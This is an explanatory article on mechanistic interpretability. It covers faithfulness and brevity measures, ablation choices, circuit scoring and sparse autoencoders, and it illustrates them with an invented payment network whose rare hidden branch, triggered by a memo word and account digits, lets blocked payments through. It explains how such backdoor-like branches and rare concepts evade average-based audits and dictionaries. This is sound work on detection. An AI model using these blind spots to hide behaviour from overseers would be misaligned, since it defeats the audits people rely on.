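# Transparency functions: describing a neural network's weights in human terms, briefly and faithfully

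## What a transparency function takes in and what it must return

A transparency function takes the weights of a trained neural network and returns a human-readable description of what the network computes. The work can be done by a program, a person or both together. The description can be a diagram, a page of pseudocode (program-like text meant for human readers) or a few paragraphs of prose. Researchers mostly call this work interpretability, or mechanistic interpretability when the goal is to recover the network's internal steps. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the most ambitious form of that goal is a complete specification of the computation, perhaps as pseudocode.

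People want such descriptions because nobody writes the rules that a network follows. Engineers choose the wiring, and a training program then adjusts the weights, which number in the billions in large networks, until the outputs fit the training data. Developers can test the network on as many examples as they like, but they won't learn what it does on an input they did not think of, which may be the input that matters for a safety check. The weights determine what the network does on that input too, but there are far too many of them to read. A usable description therefore has to leave things out, and the parts that look safest to leave out are those that hardly ever affect the output.

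### A small network with a rare branch

A network is a mathematical function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. Its weights *w* determine the output *f_w(x)* for each input *x*. Once training stops, *w* stays fixed, and so does the output for every possible input, including those no one ever tries.

Take an invented network that screens payments for a bank with a limit of $100,000 per payment. It has three inputs:

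- *a*, the amount in thousands of dollars
- *p*, which is 1 if the memo line contains a certain word and 0 otherwise
- *q*, which is 1 if the sender's account number ends in a certain three digits and 0 otherwise

From these the network computes two intermediate values and a score:

- *h₁* = max(0, *a* − 5)
- *h₂* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)
- *s* = *h₁* − 100*h₂*

The bank blocks a payment when *s* is above zero. An ordinary payment of $8,000 gives *h₁* = 3 and *h₂* = 0, so *s* = 3 and the bank blocks it. If the same payment contains both the word and the three digits, *h₂* becomes 1, *s* drops to −97 and the bank allows it.

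The computational graph of this network has six nodes (the inputs, *h₁*, *h₂* and *s*) and five edges, one for each weight that carries a value from node to node. A feature is a unit or direction inside a network that responds to one recognisable property of the input. Here *h₁* is a feature for "large payment" and *h₂* is a feature for "carries both marks". In real networks, researchers generally can't read features off single neurons and have to infer them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles for this reason.

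A circuit is a subset of the graph that is supposed to account for some behaviour. The path from *a* through *h₁* to *s* is a circuit for blocking large payments. A branch is a group of components that affects the output only when the input meets some condition. Here, *p*, *q* and *h₂* form a branch. If the word and the digits occur independently, each in one payment in a thousand, the branch acts on one payment in a million, so it is a rare branch.

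Researchers find out what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its value with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. Setting *h₁* to zero stops all blocking, but setting *h₂* to zero changes nothing on ordinary payments, because *h₂* is already zero on them. A test batch of 10,000 payments has only about a 1% chance of containing a payment with both marks. So someone could write "this network blocks payments over $5,000", check it against the batch, and find no error, yet miss how the network treats payments with both marks, which an auditor would want to know.

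### What the description has to do

A transparency function *T* turns the weights *w* into a description, *d* = *T(w)*. It also needs the network's architecture, because the weights can't be interpreted without knowing what each one multiplies. Many procedures also run the network on sample inputs and record its internal values, so the description can miss whatever the sample doesn't cover.

*T* does not cover the software around the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model, which returns probabilities for the next piece of text, from the system that engineers build on it, which chooses the text, calls other tools and may run the model many times. So a good account of the weights can explain little about such a system.

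A worthless *d* is easy to produce. A printout of the weights matches the network exactly on every input, but reading seven billion of them at one number a second would take a person about 220 years, and they still wouldn't understand the network. "It answers questions helpfully" takes two seconds to read, but it fits nearly every chat model released, so nobody could use it to tell a model with a hidden branch from one without.

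A shorter description is not always a better explanation, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a zip file is shorter than the original data but explains nothing more. The description has to be short enough to work through in concepts that its reader has or can learn, and they accept that the best explanation therefore depends on the reader. It also depends on what the reader wants to do. An engineer who hopes to nudge a network's behaviour can use an account that is too coarse for an auditor who must give a guarantee.

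A description can match a network in its outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, or in its internal steps, which they call explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires the values the description gives for each layer to be close to those the network produces there. A long enough table of payments and verdicts would match the payment network's outputs perfectly without revealing anything about how it computes them.

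Either kind of match holds over some set of inputs, and the description has to state that set. For example, "Blocks payments over $5,000" is exactly right for payments that carry at most one of the marks, but wrong as a claim about all payments.

The last requirement, which justifies the effort, is that a reader should be able to work out what happens on inputs nobody has tried. From the formula for *h₂* and the weight of −100, anyone can deduce that a $90,000 payment with both marks goes through, without having seen one. Even a long log of test results wouldn't show this unless it included such a payment.

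### Following a model and operating it

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three meanings of model transparency. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive meaning, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure and holds when, for example, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution.

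Simulatability favours small models of any type. Lipton denied that any family of models is readable by nature, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also noted that "small" can describe either the whole model or the computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. One prediction uses only the questions along one path, while the whole tree may contain thousands. Tracing that path explains one output, which is much easier than describing the whole model.

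The difference matters when a model has a fault that doesn't affect the case being explained. Lipton cites a model from Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave lower risks to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients might have received less of it. An explanation of the prediction for a patient without asthma could leave this rule out, but a description of the whole model would have to include it. Many explanations of single outputs are also post hoc, Lipton's term for explanations that give useful information about a prediction, often in fluent prose, without tracing the mechanism that produced it.

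A simulatable model is good enough for some problems. The LessWrong essay *how transparency changed over time* describes a 2018 competition to predict credit risk, in which the winning team used a two-layer model that adds up separate contributions and still had competitive accuracy. When the inputs are images, nobody can follow the computation in their head, so simulatability is not a usable standard.

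Another LessWrong post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, raises a more basic objection. Requiring that a person be able to step through a model in reasonable time and reach the same decisions would rule out every superhuman system by definition, because a model that meets this standard is no better than a person at the task. The post's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method for playing board games in which a program explores many possible continuations and favours the moves that turn out well. A programmer understands this method completely, even though no human can carry it out fast enough to match the program.

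The post therefore distinguishes two kinds of simulatability. Decision simulatability means a person can step through the procedure and arrive at the same output. Theory simulatability means a person can study the algorithm for a few hours and then carry it out with pen and blank paper, without the source material. Tree search is theory simulatable because someone who has learned the method could work out a move given enough time, but a matrix of weights is not, because the person wouldn't know what to do once the numbers were taken away.

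Commenters found problems with this definition. One pointed out that training might discover a radically simple rule that no human knew, and the resulting model would be both superhuman and easy to step through. Another argued that anyone who knows the training data and the starting weights could in principle retrain the network on paper. The author replied that this would make the training procedure transparent but leave the trained network opaque, which seems right. Large decision trees were a harder case, since nobody can memorise one after an afternoon's study either. The author conceded that the definition was loose and offered "practically simulatable" as a better phrase. The definition still captures something that a transparency function should provide, which is a description that a reader can absorb and then apply to a new input.

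### Mechanistic transparency

Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley had already proposed a way to do this in a post that CHAI announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He used "mechanistic transparency" to mean tools that take a network and return something like pseudocode for the algorithm it implements, which developers could read without running the system.

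The pseudocode may use high-level operations such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each can be expanded into its own pseudocode. Ideally, the expansion continues until a person could understand each piece within an hour using pen and paper. Developers can then check faithfulness directly by substituting the pieces back in, level by level. The result should be the original network, or one so close that the differences do not matter. If it is only close, Filan suggested, developers should presumably deploy the rebuilt network, because they have an exact explanation of that one.

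Filan also ruled out descriptions that stay short and accurate by naming complicated parts without explaining them. For example, one could describe a 256-layer image classifier as "apply *f₁*, then apply *f₂*", where *f₁* is the first 128 layers and *f₂* is the rest. He wanted the parts to be things like edge detectors that feed into detectors for floppy ears.

A large network may not have a readable version of this kind. Training rewards good outputs whether or not anyone can follow the computation, so faithful pseudocode might contain more interactions than any team could keep track of. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* predicted that extraction would be very hard in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful, and conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that the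 whole project is intractable without it.

### Tree regularization, an early trade-off

If networks are unreadable because training doesn't reward readability, one remedy is to add such a reward. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu et al., 2017) tried this on small networks for time-series data, including medical tasks on sepsis and HIV. Its method, tree regularization, is now mainly of historical interest, but the paper gave an early and unusually clear measurement of the conflict between brevity and accuracy.

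During training they fitted a decision tree to the network's own predictions and measured the tree's average path length, meaning the number of questions that an input meets on average before it gets an answer. The training program then minimised

prediction error + λ × average path length,

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a simpler tree. Ordinary training needs a smooth quantity that it can push down in small steps, and average path length is not smooth, because a slight change in the weights may leave the tree as it was or suddenly rearrange it. Wu and colleagues got round this with a second network that learned to estimate the path length from the weights of the first, and they retrained it as those weights drifted. The whole arrangement nearly doubled the training time.

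Average path length measures how hard it is to explain one typical output, so rare cases barely affect it. If 999,999 inputs in a million need two questions and the last one needs forty, the average is about 2.00004. A count of the tree's nodes would include every question on the long path, and Wu and colleagues chose the average over the node count with outliers in mind. This is reasonable for a doctor who wants to follow most predictions quickly, but a person checking for hidden behaviour cares about the outliers.

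The resulting trees agreed with their networks on about 85 to 90% of test examples, ranging from 81 to 93% across individual tasks. The networks performed much better than simple decision trees trained directly on the same tasks, which is a reason to keep the networks. Any accuracy advantage a network has over its own tree must come from the 10 to 15% of examples on which they disagree.

The fitting procedure also limited what a tree could show. Wu and colleagues required at least five training examples at each endpoint of a tree and pruned the trees on held-out data. A decision tree could represent the payment network perfectly with three questions (is the amount over $5,000, is the word present, do the digits match?). But a training set would need about five million payments to include, on average, five with both marks. With fewer payments, a tree fitted under the five-example rule would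 most likely stop at the first question.

In the comments on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a reader asked about the agreement figure, "How to interpret what the neural network is doing the rest of the time?" The author answered that he was not proposing trees as a safety method. He hoped that a penalty of this sort might make a network easier to inspect in general, whether or not anybody used the tree. The commenter then asked what happens if something goes wrong, the developers look inside, and it is one of the 10 to 15% of cases where the network and the tree disagree. The author said he had no good response on hand and would have to think for much longer.

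His first answer may still be correct, but the agreement figure only compares outputs, so it isn't evidence for that answer. The figure is also an average, so it would be the same whether the disagreements involved borderline patients scattered through the data, on whom any two methods might differ, or a single group of patients whom the network handles by a separate rule.

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) addressed part of the problem in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. Where one tree fit the whole network poorly, they trained the network to resemble a separate small tree in each of several regions of the input. This can reveal a rule specific to one group of patients, but people must define the regions in advance and be able to interpret them, so it doesn't help with a branch whose condition nobody has thought of.

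## Measuring brevity and faithfulness, and the lower limit on length

Wu and colleagues measured brevity by the average number of questions on a path through a decision tree, and faithfulness by how often the tree and the network gave the same output. Researchers who describe networks as circuits use other measures, and the same circuit can score very differently on two reasonable ones.

### Measures of length

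The simplest measure of a circuit's length is the number of nodes or edges it keeps, often as a fraction of the whole graph. Edges carry more information than nodes because, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues note in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), two circuits can keep the same components and connect them differently. Counts are comparable only between graphs drawn at the same level of detail. For example, Geng and colleagues give the size of one published circuit as 24 edges and of another as 8 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), and those numbers don't show which circuit is shorter.

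Counting components also treats them all as equal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the number of entities in an explanation its parsimony, and warn that this measure can count a very complex entity the same as a very simple one. For example, Filan's "apply *f₁*, then apply *f₂*" has only two entities, but each is 128 layers deep.

Two alternative measures of brevity are conciseness and Kolmogorov complexity. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, given the background theory the reader already holds. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Counting bits lets us compare a graph with a page of prose, but the count depends on what the reader already knows. An engineer needs only the 13 characters of "edge detector", while a reader who doesn't know the term needs several paragraphs.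 Kolmogorov complexity depends much less on the reader, but no procedure can compute it in general, and the shortest program may be unreadable.

A third approach counts the steps a reader needs to check the description. Filan's hour with pen and paper is a rough version of this. For a formal proof, we can count the steps a computer takes to verify it.

Lipton's distinction between one prediction and the whole model applies to all these measures, and shortening the description of one can lengthen the description of the other. In *Sparsify*, a research agenda built around sparse autoencoders, Sharkey (2024) argued that penalizing active features shortens descriptions. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a few active features from a long list. A commenter, Erik, replied that the penalty shortens only the description of a single input, because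 the list of possible features gets longer. With enough features, exactly one could be active on each input, and the description would be an index of the dataset. Sharkey agreed that this would be a bad outcome and said a good description should find regularities that recur across inputs, but he had no formal definition that would enforce this.

### Measures of faithfulness

To compare two lists of probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word), researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

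*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) × ln(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)),

where *p*(*t*) is the probability that the full network gives to token *t*, *q*(*t*) is the probability that the circuit gives it, and the sum runs over all tokens. The answer is in nats, and it is zero only when the two lists match.

Much of the work on circuits uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Suppose the network gives "Mary" 80%, "John" 10% and other tokens 10%, while a circuit gives them 60%, 30% and the same 10%. Both put "Mary" first, so comparing only their top answers would show no difference, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.12 nats.

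Researchers also compare logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. Here that difference is 2.08 for the network and 0.69 for the circuit, so a circuit that is perfect by another measure recovers only a third of the network's logit difference.

To report the share of performance recovered, researchers usually subtract a baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses

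faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(network) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is any score on the task and "nothing" means the network with every component ablated. A circuit with faithfulness 1 does as well as the network, and one with faithfulness 0 does no better than the ablated shell. The ratio can also leave this range. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software library for circuit research, recommends reporting negative values instead of rounding them up to zero, because a negative value means the intervention pushed performance below the baseline.

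Some researchers measure faithfulness at several circuit sizes and summarise the curve. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two ways to do this, using either the area under the curve or the area between the curve and 1, where 1 means that the circuit matches the network's own score. Overshooting that score improves a circuit's result on the first measure but worsens it on the second, so the second is better if the aim is to describe the network.

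Large circuits tend to score well because they keep more of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) controls for this by comparing each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. All 75 of its circuits scored better than all of their random sets. This test is easy to pass, but a circuit that failed it would be uninformative.

### Matching the internal steps

All these scores compare outputs, so they don't show which steps the network takes to produce those outputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit ε-faithful when its performance on a task is within a tolerance ε of the full network's, and defines strong non-uniqueness as two ε-faithful circuits sharing few of their edges. Both circuits would get nearly perfect output scores, even if the intact network relies on only one.

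Researchers can narrow this down by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If performance collapses, the network needed the circuit; if not, other components may be compensating for the loss, as *Slaying the Hydra* notes. *MechRL* (2026) adds a comparison with circuits that people had already worked out by hand, on the grounds that a high faithfulness score can be an artefact of the search. This comparison is useful evidence, but it assumes that the hand-derived circuits are correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams whose explanations of the same model each appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

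The direct test is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, for which the description also has to state the intermediate values.

### One objective for both

For a fixed network *f*, the search for a short and faithful description *d* can be written as a single problem. Choose *d* to minimise

average over inputs *x* of *D*(*f*(*x*)‖*d*(*x*)) + λ × length(*d*).

This has the same form as tree regularization, except that only the description changes, not the weights. If length is the number of edges and λ is 0.001, the search drops any edge whose removal raises the average divergence by less than 0.001 nats. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* defines circuit discovery this way, as a search for the set of edges that minimizes expected loss plus a penalty on size.

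No value of λ is correct for every purpose, so researchers tend to run the search with many values and plot the best faithfulness they can get at each length. *MechRL* compares circuits at matched faithfulness, where the smaller one is better. Sharkey describes most of his agenda as an attempt to improve this curve.

The average can be replaced by a maximum:

largest *D*(*f*(*x*)‖*d*(*x*)) over all *x* in a stated set *X* + λ × length(*d*).

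Leaving out a branch adds to the average error in proportion to how often the branch acts, so omitting a rare branch adds little. The maximum error reflects the full size of the error, even if it occurs on only one input. For example, the description "Blocks payments over $5,000" has a tiny average error on the payment network but a large maximum error.

The maximum has its own problems. Someone has to choose *X*. For the payment network it can be every payment up to the $100,000 limit, but for a language model the set of all prompts of a given length is enormous and consists mostly of gibberish. A description might need many extra pages to cover inputs that nobody cares about. The maximum is also harder to estimate by sampling. The average error over 10,000 prompts is a decent estimate of the true average, but the largest error among them is only a lower bound on the largest error overall.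 Getting an upper bound requires checking every input or proving something about all of them.

Taking the maximum KL divergence is also awkward because the measure has no upper limit. If the network gives a token a 50% chance and the circuit gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, the divergence on that prompt is nearly 10 nats. A bounded measure, such as the largest change in any token's probability, would be easier to interpret.

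### How the choice of ablation changes the score

To compute *d*(*x*) for a circuit in the formulas above, researchers have to replace the inputs that its components normally receive from parts of the network the description leaves out. They can use zeros (zero ablation), averages over a set of prompts (mean ablation) or values from another prompt (resample ablation). In the counterfactual version of resampling, the other prompt is a near copy with the relevant information changed, such as the same sentence with different names. A newer method, optimal ablation, uses a constant tuned to minimize the loss.

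*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The procedures involved six choices, including which replacement value to use, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at positions the circuit leaves out.

They then re-scored an IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2, a small language model. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference, using mean ablation of nodes at specific positions. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position than at specific ones. Some combinations produced scores below zero.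 Using more prompts to compute the mean raised the score.

The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after taking percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues took a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave substantially higher figures. For example, suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Near-zero denominators probably also explain some of the outliers Miller and colleagues found, which reached tens of thousands of percent.

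Scores on individual prompts can vary widely around an average of 87%. With the method held fixed, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case as well.

Two ablation methods can give different circuits without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer (the design behind most language models) whose weights came from a compiler instead of training, so they knew its algorithm exactly. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation erases this information, so the circuit has to include the edge. With resampling the edge can be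 left out, because any other prompt supplies the same positions.

An earlier study had scored three search methods that used resampling against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and all three appeared to fall short. Against the circuit that is correct under resampling, all three scored perfectly. Both circuits are correct, but for different tasks, because the circuit has to compute positions under zero ablation, whereas resampling provides them.

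### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson explain why scores vary so much by separating two effects of replacing a value. Deletion removes information that the network needed, and only this effect measures how much a component matters. Spoofing adds false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never came up in training.

In the payment network, for example, resampling *h₂* from a payment that carries both marks would set it to 1 on an ordinary $8,000 payment, and the score would drop to −97. The component hadn't been doing anything for that payment, so the drop would come entirely from spoofing, not deletion.

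Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as any constant replacement can. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the current input gives a lower expected loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their expected losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson find the constants by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks.

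On IOI in GPT-2, the loss from optimally ablating the median component was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing. Among circuits of 1,000 edges, the best under optimal ablation had 88% lower divergence than the best under resampling and 62% lower than the best under mean ablation.

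Circuits found by hand also compared better with automatically found ones under optimal ablation. Under the older methods, an automated search could find smaller IOI circuits with 84 to 85% less divergence than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less divergence. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since the people who built the circuit understood the mechanism well. This inference is plausible, but somewhat circular if the score is then used to judge whether such circuits are right.

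Optimal ablation gives a fairer estimate of average importance, but it does not protect against rare behaviour, which further limits its use as a safety check. Its constants minimise an average, so they suit common inputs. In the payment network, the best constant for *h₂* is zero or very close to it, and the circuit that runs from *a* through *h₁* would get an almost perfect score with the hidden branch switched off.

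### Better scores for worse circuits

The instability would matter less if every method ranked circuits in the same order. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of equally sized circuits, which four automated search methods had found for four tasks in pretrained language models. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence on one set of prompts, then checked how often it answered correctly on new prompts. On most tasks, a correct answer was one that matched the full network's.

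With resampling, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on the new prompts in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. With zero ablation, the figure was 38 to 44%. A separate experiment used random edits of published circuits, with size held fixed. On a task about comparing years, such reversals rose from 4% of pairs under resampling to 53% under zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In those reversed pairs, the circuit with the better score lost an average of 26 percentage points of performance.

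Under resampling the losses were small, averaging between 0.9 and 2 points for the circuits that the search methods found. Some reversals are also to be expected, because KL divergence and the top answer measure different things, as the "Mary" example showed. Geng and colleagues also used resampling in the test on new prompts, so that test doesn't show how the circuit behaves without ablation. The large losses under zero ablation are harder to dismiss. Replacing KL divergence with logit difference or probability difference didn't help much either, because reversals occurred about as often.

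To find the cause of the reversals, they took 100 reversed pairs, put some of the network's original values back into the gaps, and scored both circuits again. In 96 cases this put the better circuit ahead. In 60 cases they needed to restore only about 5% of the groups of missing connections, typically those leading into a single component. The ranking could therefore depend on a few inputs that neither circuit included.

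The description should therefore include the replacement values. "These 963 edges perform the task" is incomplete without the values on the remaining edges, and those values add to the description's length.

### Counting descriptions

However researchers settle these questions, a description's length limits how much it can convey. There are only 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so they can distinguish at most 2ⁿ networks. To give each of *N* networks its own description, at least some descriptions must be about log₂ *N* bits long.

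A 500-word page, at six characters a word (counting the space) and eight bits a character, is 24,000 bits. A 10-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹³ bits, about 3.3 billion times as long. If every possible setting of its weights had a one-page description, an enormous number of settings would therefore have to share each page.

This doesn't prove that any particular network needs a long description. A network whose weights are all zero has a very short one. Training reaches only a small part of the possible weight settings, though nobody knows how small. For a reader who has the dataset, one page of the form "Run this program on this dataset with this random seed" could specify 10 terabytes of weights exactly, but it wouldn't explain what the network does.

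Many settings of the weights also compute the same function. Doubling *h₂* in the payment network and halving its weight to −50 would leave every score the same. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the function unchanged, but exact symmetries like this shorten the description very little. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, each with 10,000 incoming and 10,000 outgoing weights of 16 bits, the weights take up 3.2 billion bits. Ignoring the order of the neurons saves about 118,000 of them, or 0.004%.

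Allowing some error can shorten the description far more. If a description only has to be within ε of the network, the lower limit on its length is log₂ *N*(ε) bits, where *N*(ε) is the smallest number of descriptions such that every network under consideration lies within ε of at least one of them. This limit shrinks as ε grows, but nobody has calculated it for a large language model.

The minimum length also depends on whether ε limits the average error or the maximum. Suppose 1,000 networks are identical except that each has a different secret word that switches off its safeguards. If the words are rare enough, a single description can have an average error within ε for every network. A description with a small maximum error has to identify the word, which takes ten more bits. That is less than two characters of text, so the word fits easily in a one-page description, but finding it is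 hard.

### The "model manual" and the replies to it

A commenter named Ryan argued in response to Sharkey's agenda that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably can't be much shorter than the network. For a 10-terabyte model, he expected a "model manual" of around 10 terabytes, which he put at 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might cut this by a factor of 100, to 100,000 books. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 130 years to read those without a break.

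In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott also thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they argued, the model itself might be made far simpler and more efficient. They cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. They also argued that compression loses the edge cases, where risks often arise.

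A short description of a component is weak evidence that a simpler model could replace it. "This component detects dogs" is short because the reader already knows what a dog looks like. Nobody could build a dog detector from that sentence, so its brevity doesn't show that the detector is larger than it needs to be. The argument about edge cases is much stronger, because a description can have a low average error and still have a high maximum error, whether it is a paragraph or 100 pages long.

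Sharkey accepted Ryan's estimate as reasonable but questioned whether every use needs the full manual. He suggested that auditing a model for deception might only require explaining 0.0001% of the network and detecting when that part is active. For a 10-terabyte model, that is 10 megabytes, or about 3,300 pages, which a team could read. Other uses might need almost the full manual. But to read only 0.0001%, the team has to know which part to read and be confident that nothing relevant lies in the rest.

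Some researchers have given up on describing a network completely. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025 that he had once hoped the field would fully reverse-engineer models, but now saw it as one useful tool among many.

Accepting more error also allows a shorter description, but Erik pointed out that if a large loss of accuracy is acceptable, one could also shorten the description by training a smaller model. Sharkey replied that a smaller model with the same abilities would pack more computation into each neuron, so an account of how it handles a dataset would be about as long as before. This doesn't address Erik's point, which was about a smaller model that performs worse. A description that loses as much accuracy as a model a tenth of the size should at least be much easier to understand than that model.

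Developers can also train networks that are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. The resulting circuits were easier to follow, but the sparser networks were less capable. Making the networks larger improved this trade-off. As with tree regularization, the description applies to a newly trained network, so the method doesn't help anyone inspect an existing one.

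The most promising reply is that nobody has to read the whole manual. Ryan suggested that the structure might exist only implicitly, with the relevant parts written out when someone asks a question. Sharkey expected AI systems to do most of the work. The counting argument allows for this because it sets a minimum length only for a description that has to answer every question about a network. The answer to one yes-or-no question takes a single bit.

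Whether that bit is right depends on how the search works. Someone would already have to suspect the word in the memo line to search a manual of the payment network for it. It would be better to search for everything that can turn a blocked payment into an allowed one, which would find *h₂* as long as the manual still contains it.

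## Building a detailed graph from the weights

A complete manual needs a complete graph, and every network already comes with one. Its nodes are the neurons and its edges are the weights, and it matches the network on every input, however rare. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a neuron-by-neuron account is perfectly accurate, but objects that it is needlessly long and that its parts don't correspond to single purposes. Researchers have tried to get better parts by learning a dictionary of features, splitting up the weights, and training less tangled networks, but each approach involves a tradeoff even before any pruning.

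### Why neurons make poor nodes

Each hidden neuron in the payment network has one role, but many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

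Suppose another payment network has two neurons for three kinds of payment. A payroll payment sets the neurons to (1, 0), a refund sets them to (0, 1) and a donation sets them to (1, 1). The first neuron responds to both payroll and donations, and no neuron responds only to donations. The network can still tell the three kinds apart as long as few payments are both payroll and refund, since that combination would also give (1, 1). A graph built on these neurons would be exact, but an edge from the first neuron to the score could represent the effect of payroll, donations or both.

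In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for this mismatch in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They took directions inside the model that responded to recognisable concepts and searched all earlier layers for neurons that behaved the same way. For 82% of the directions, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the direction.

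Neurons may still be usable. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces circuits through ordinary neurons, keeps the neurons whose contribution to the output exceeds a threshold, and groups them automatically. This avoids approximating the model's internal values with a second network, but the reader still has to interpret neurons that respond to several things.

### Learning a dictionary of features

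If concepts correspond to directions, one can search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of values *x* that a model holds at one point in its computation and approximates it as

*x̂* = *b* + *f₁*(*x*)*d₁* + *f₂*(*x*)*d₂* + …,

where each *dᵢ* is a direction of length 1, *fᵢ*(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing each *fᵢ* to minimise

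average over *x* of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of all *fᵢ*(*x*)).

The squared term penalises inaccuracy, and the sum penalises activity, so most features stay at zero on most inputs. For example, the autoencoder could represent the donation (1, 1) as payroll and refund, each at strength 1 for a total of 2, or as a single diagonal direction at strength 1.41. Both reconstruct the donation exactly, but the diagonal direction has the lower penalty, so training favours giving donations their own feature.

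Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many made sense. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour and doesn't just correlate with a topic.

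The dictionaries were far from complete, though. They left up to 35% of the variance in the model's values unexplained. Many features were also dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live ones. A feature for a real but very rare concept could also be counted as dead, because one that responds once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of becoming active in the sample.

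### Why rare concepts go missing

Training minimises the average loss, so a feature gets a place in the dictionary only if it helps often enough. In the payment example, a donation feature lowers the loss by 0.59λ on each donation. If one payment in a billion is a donation, the feature lowers the average loss by 0.59λ divided by a billion, and almost any other feature in its place would lower it more.

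Templeton and colleagues found that a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of live features. Their largest dictionary would therefore tend to miss concepts that appeared much less often than once in 12 million tokens. They expected to need about a billion live features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

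These figures are from 2024 and describe a few dictionaries for a single model, so the exact threshold may not carry over to newer methods. But the reason for the threshold applies to any dictionary of limited size trained to minimize average error.

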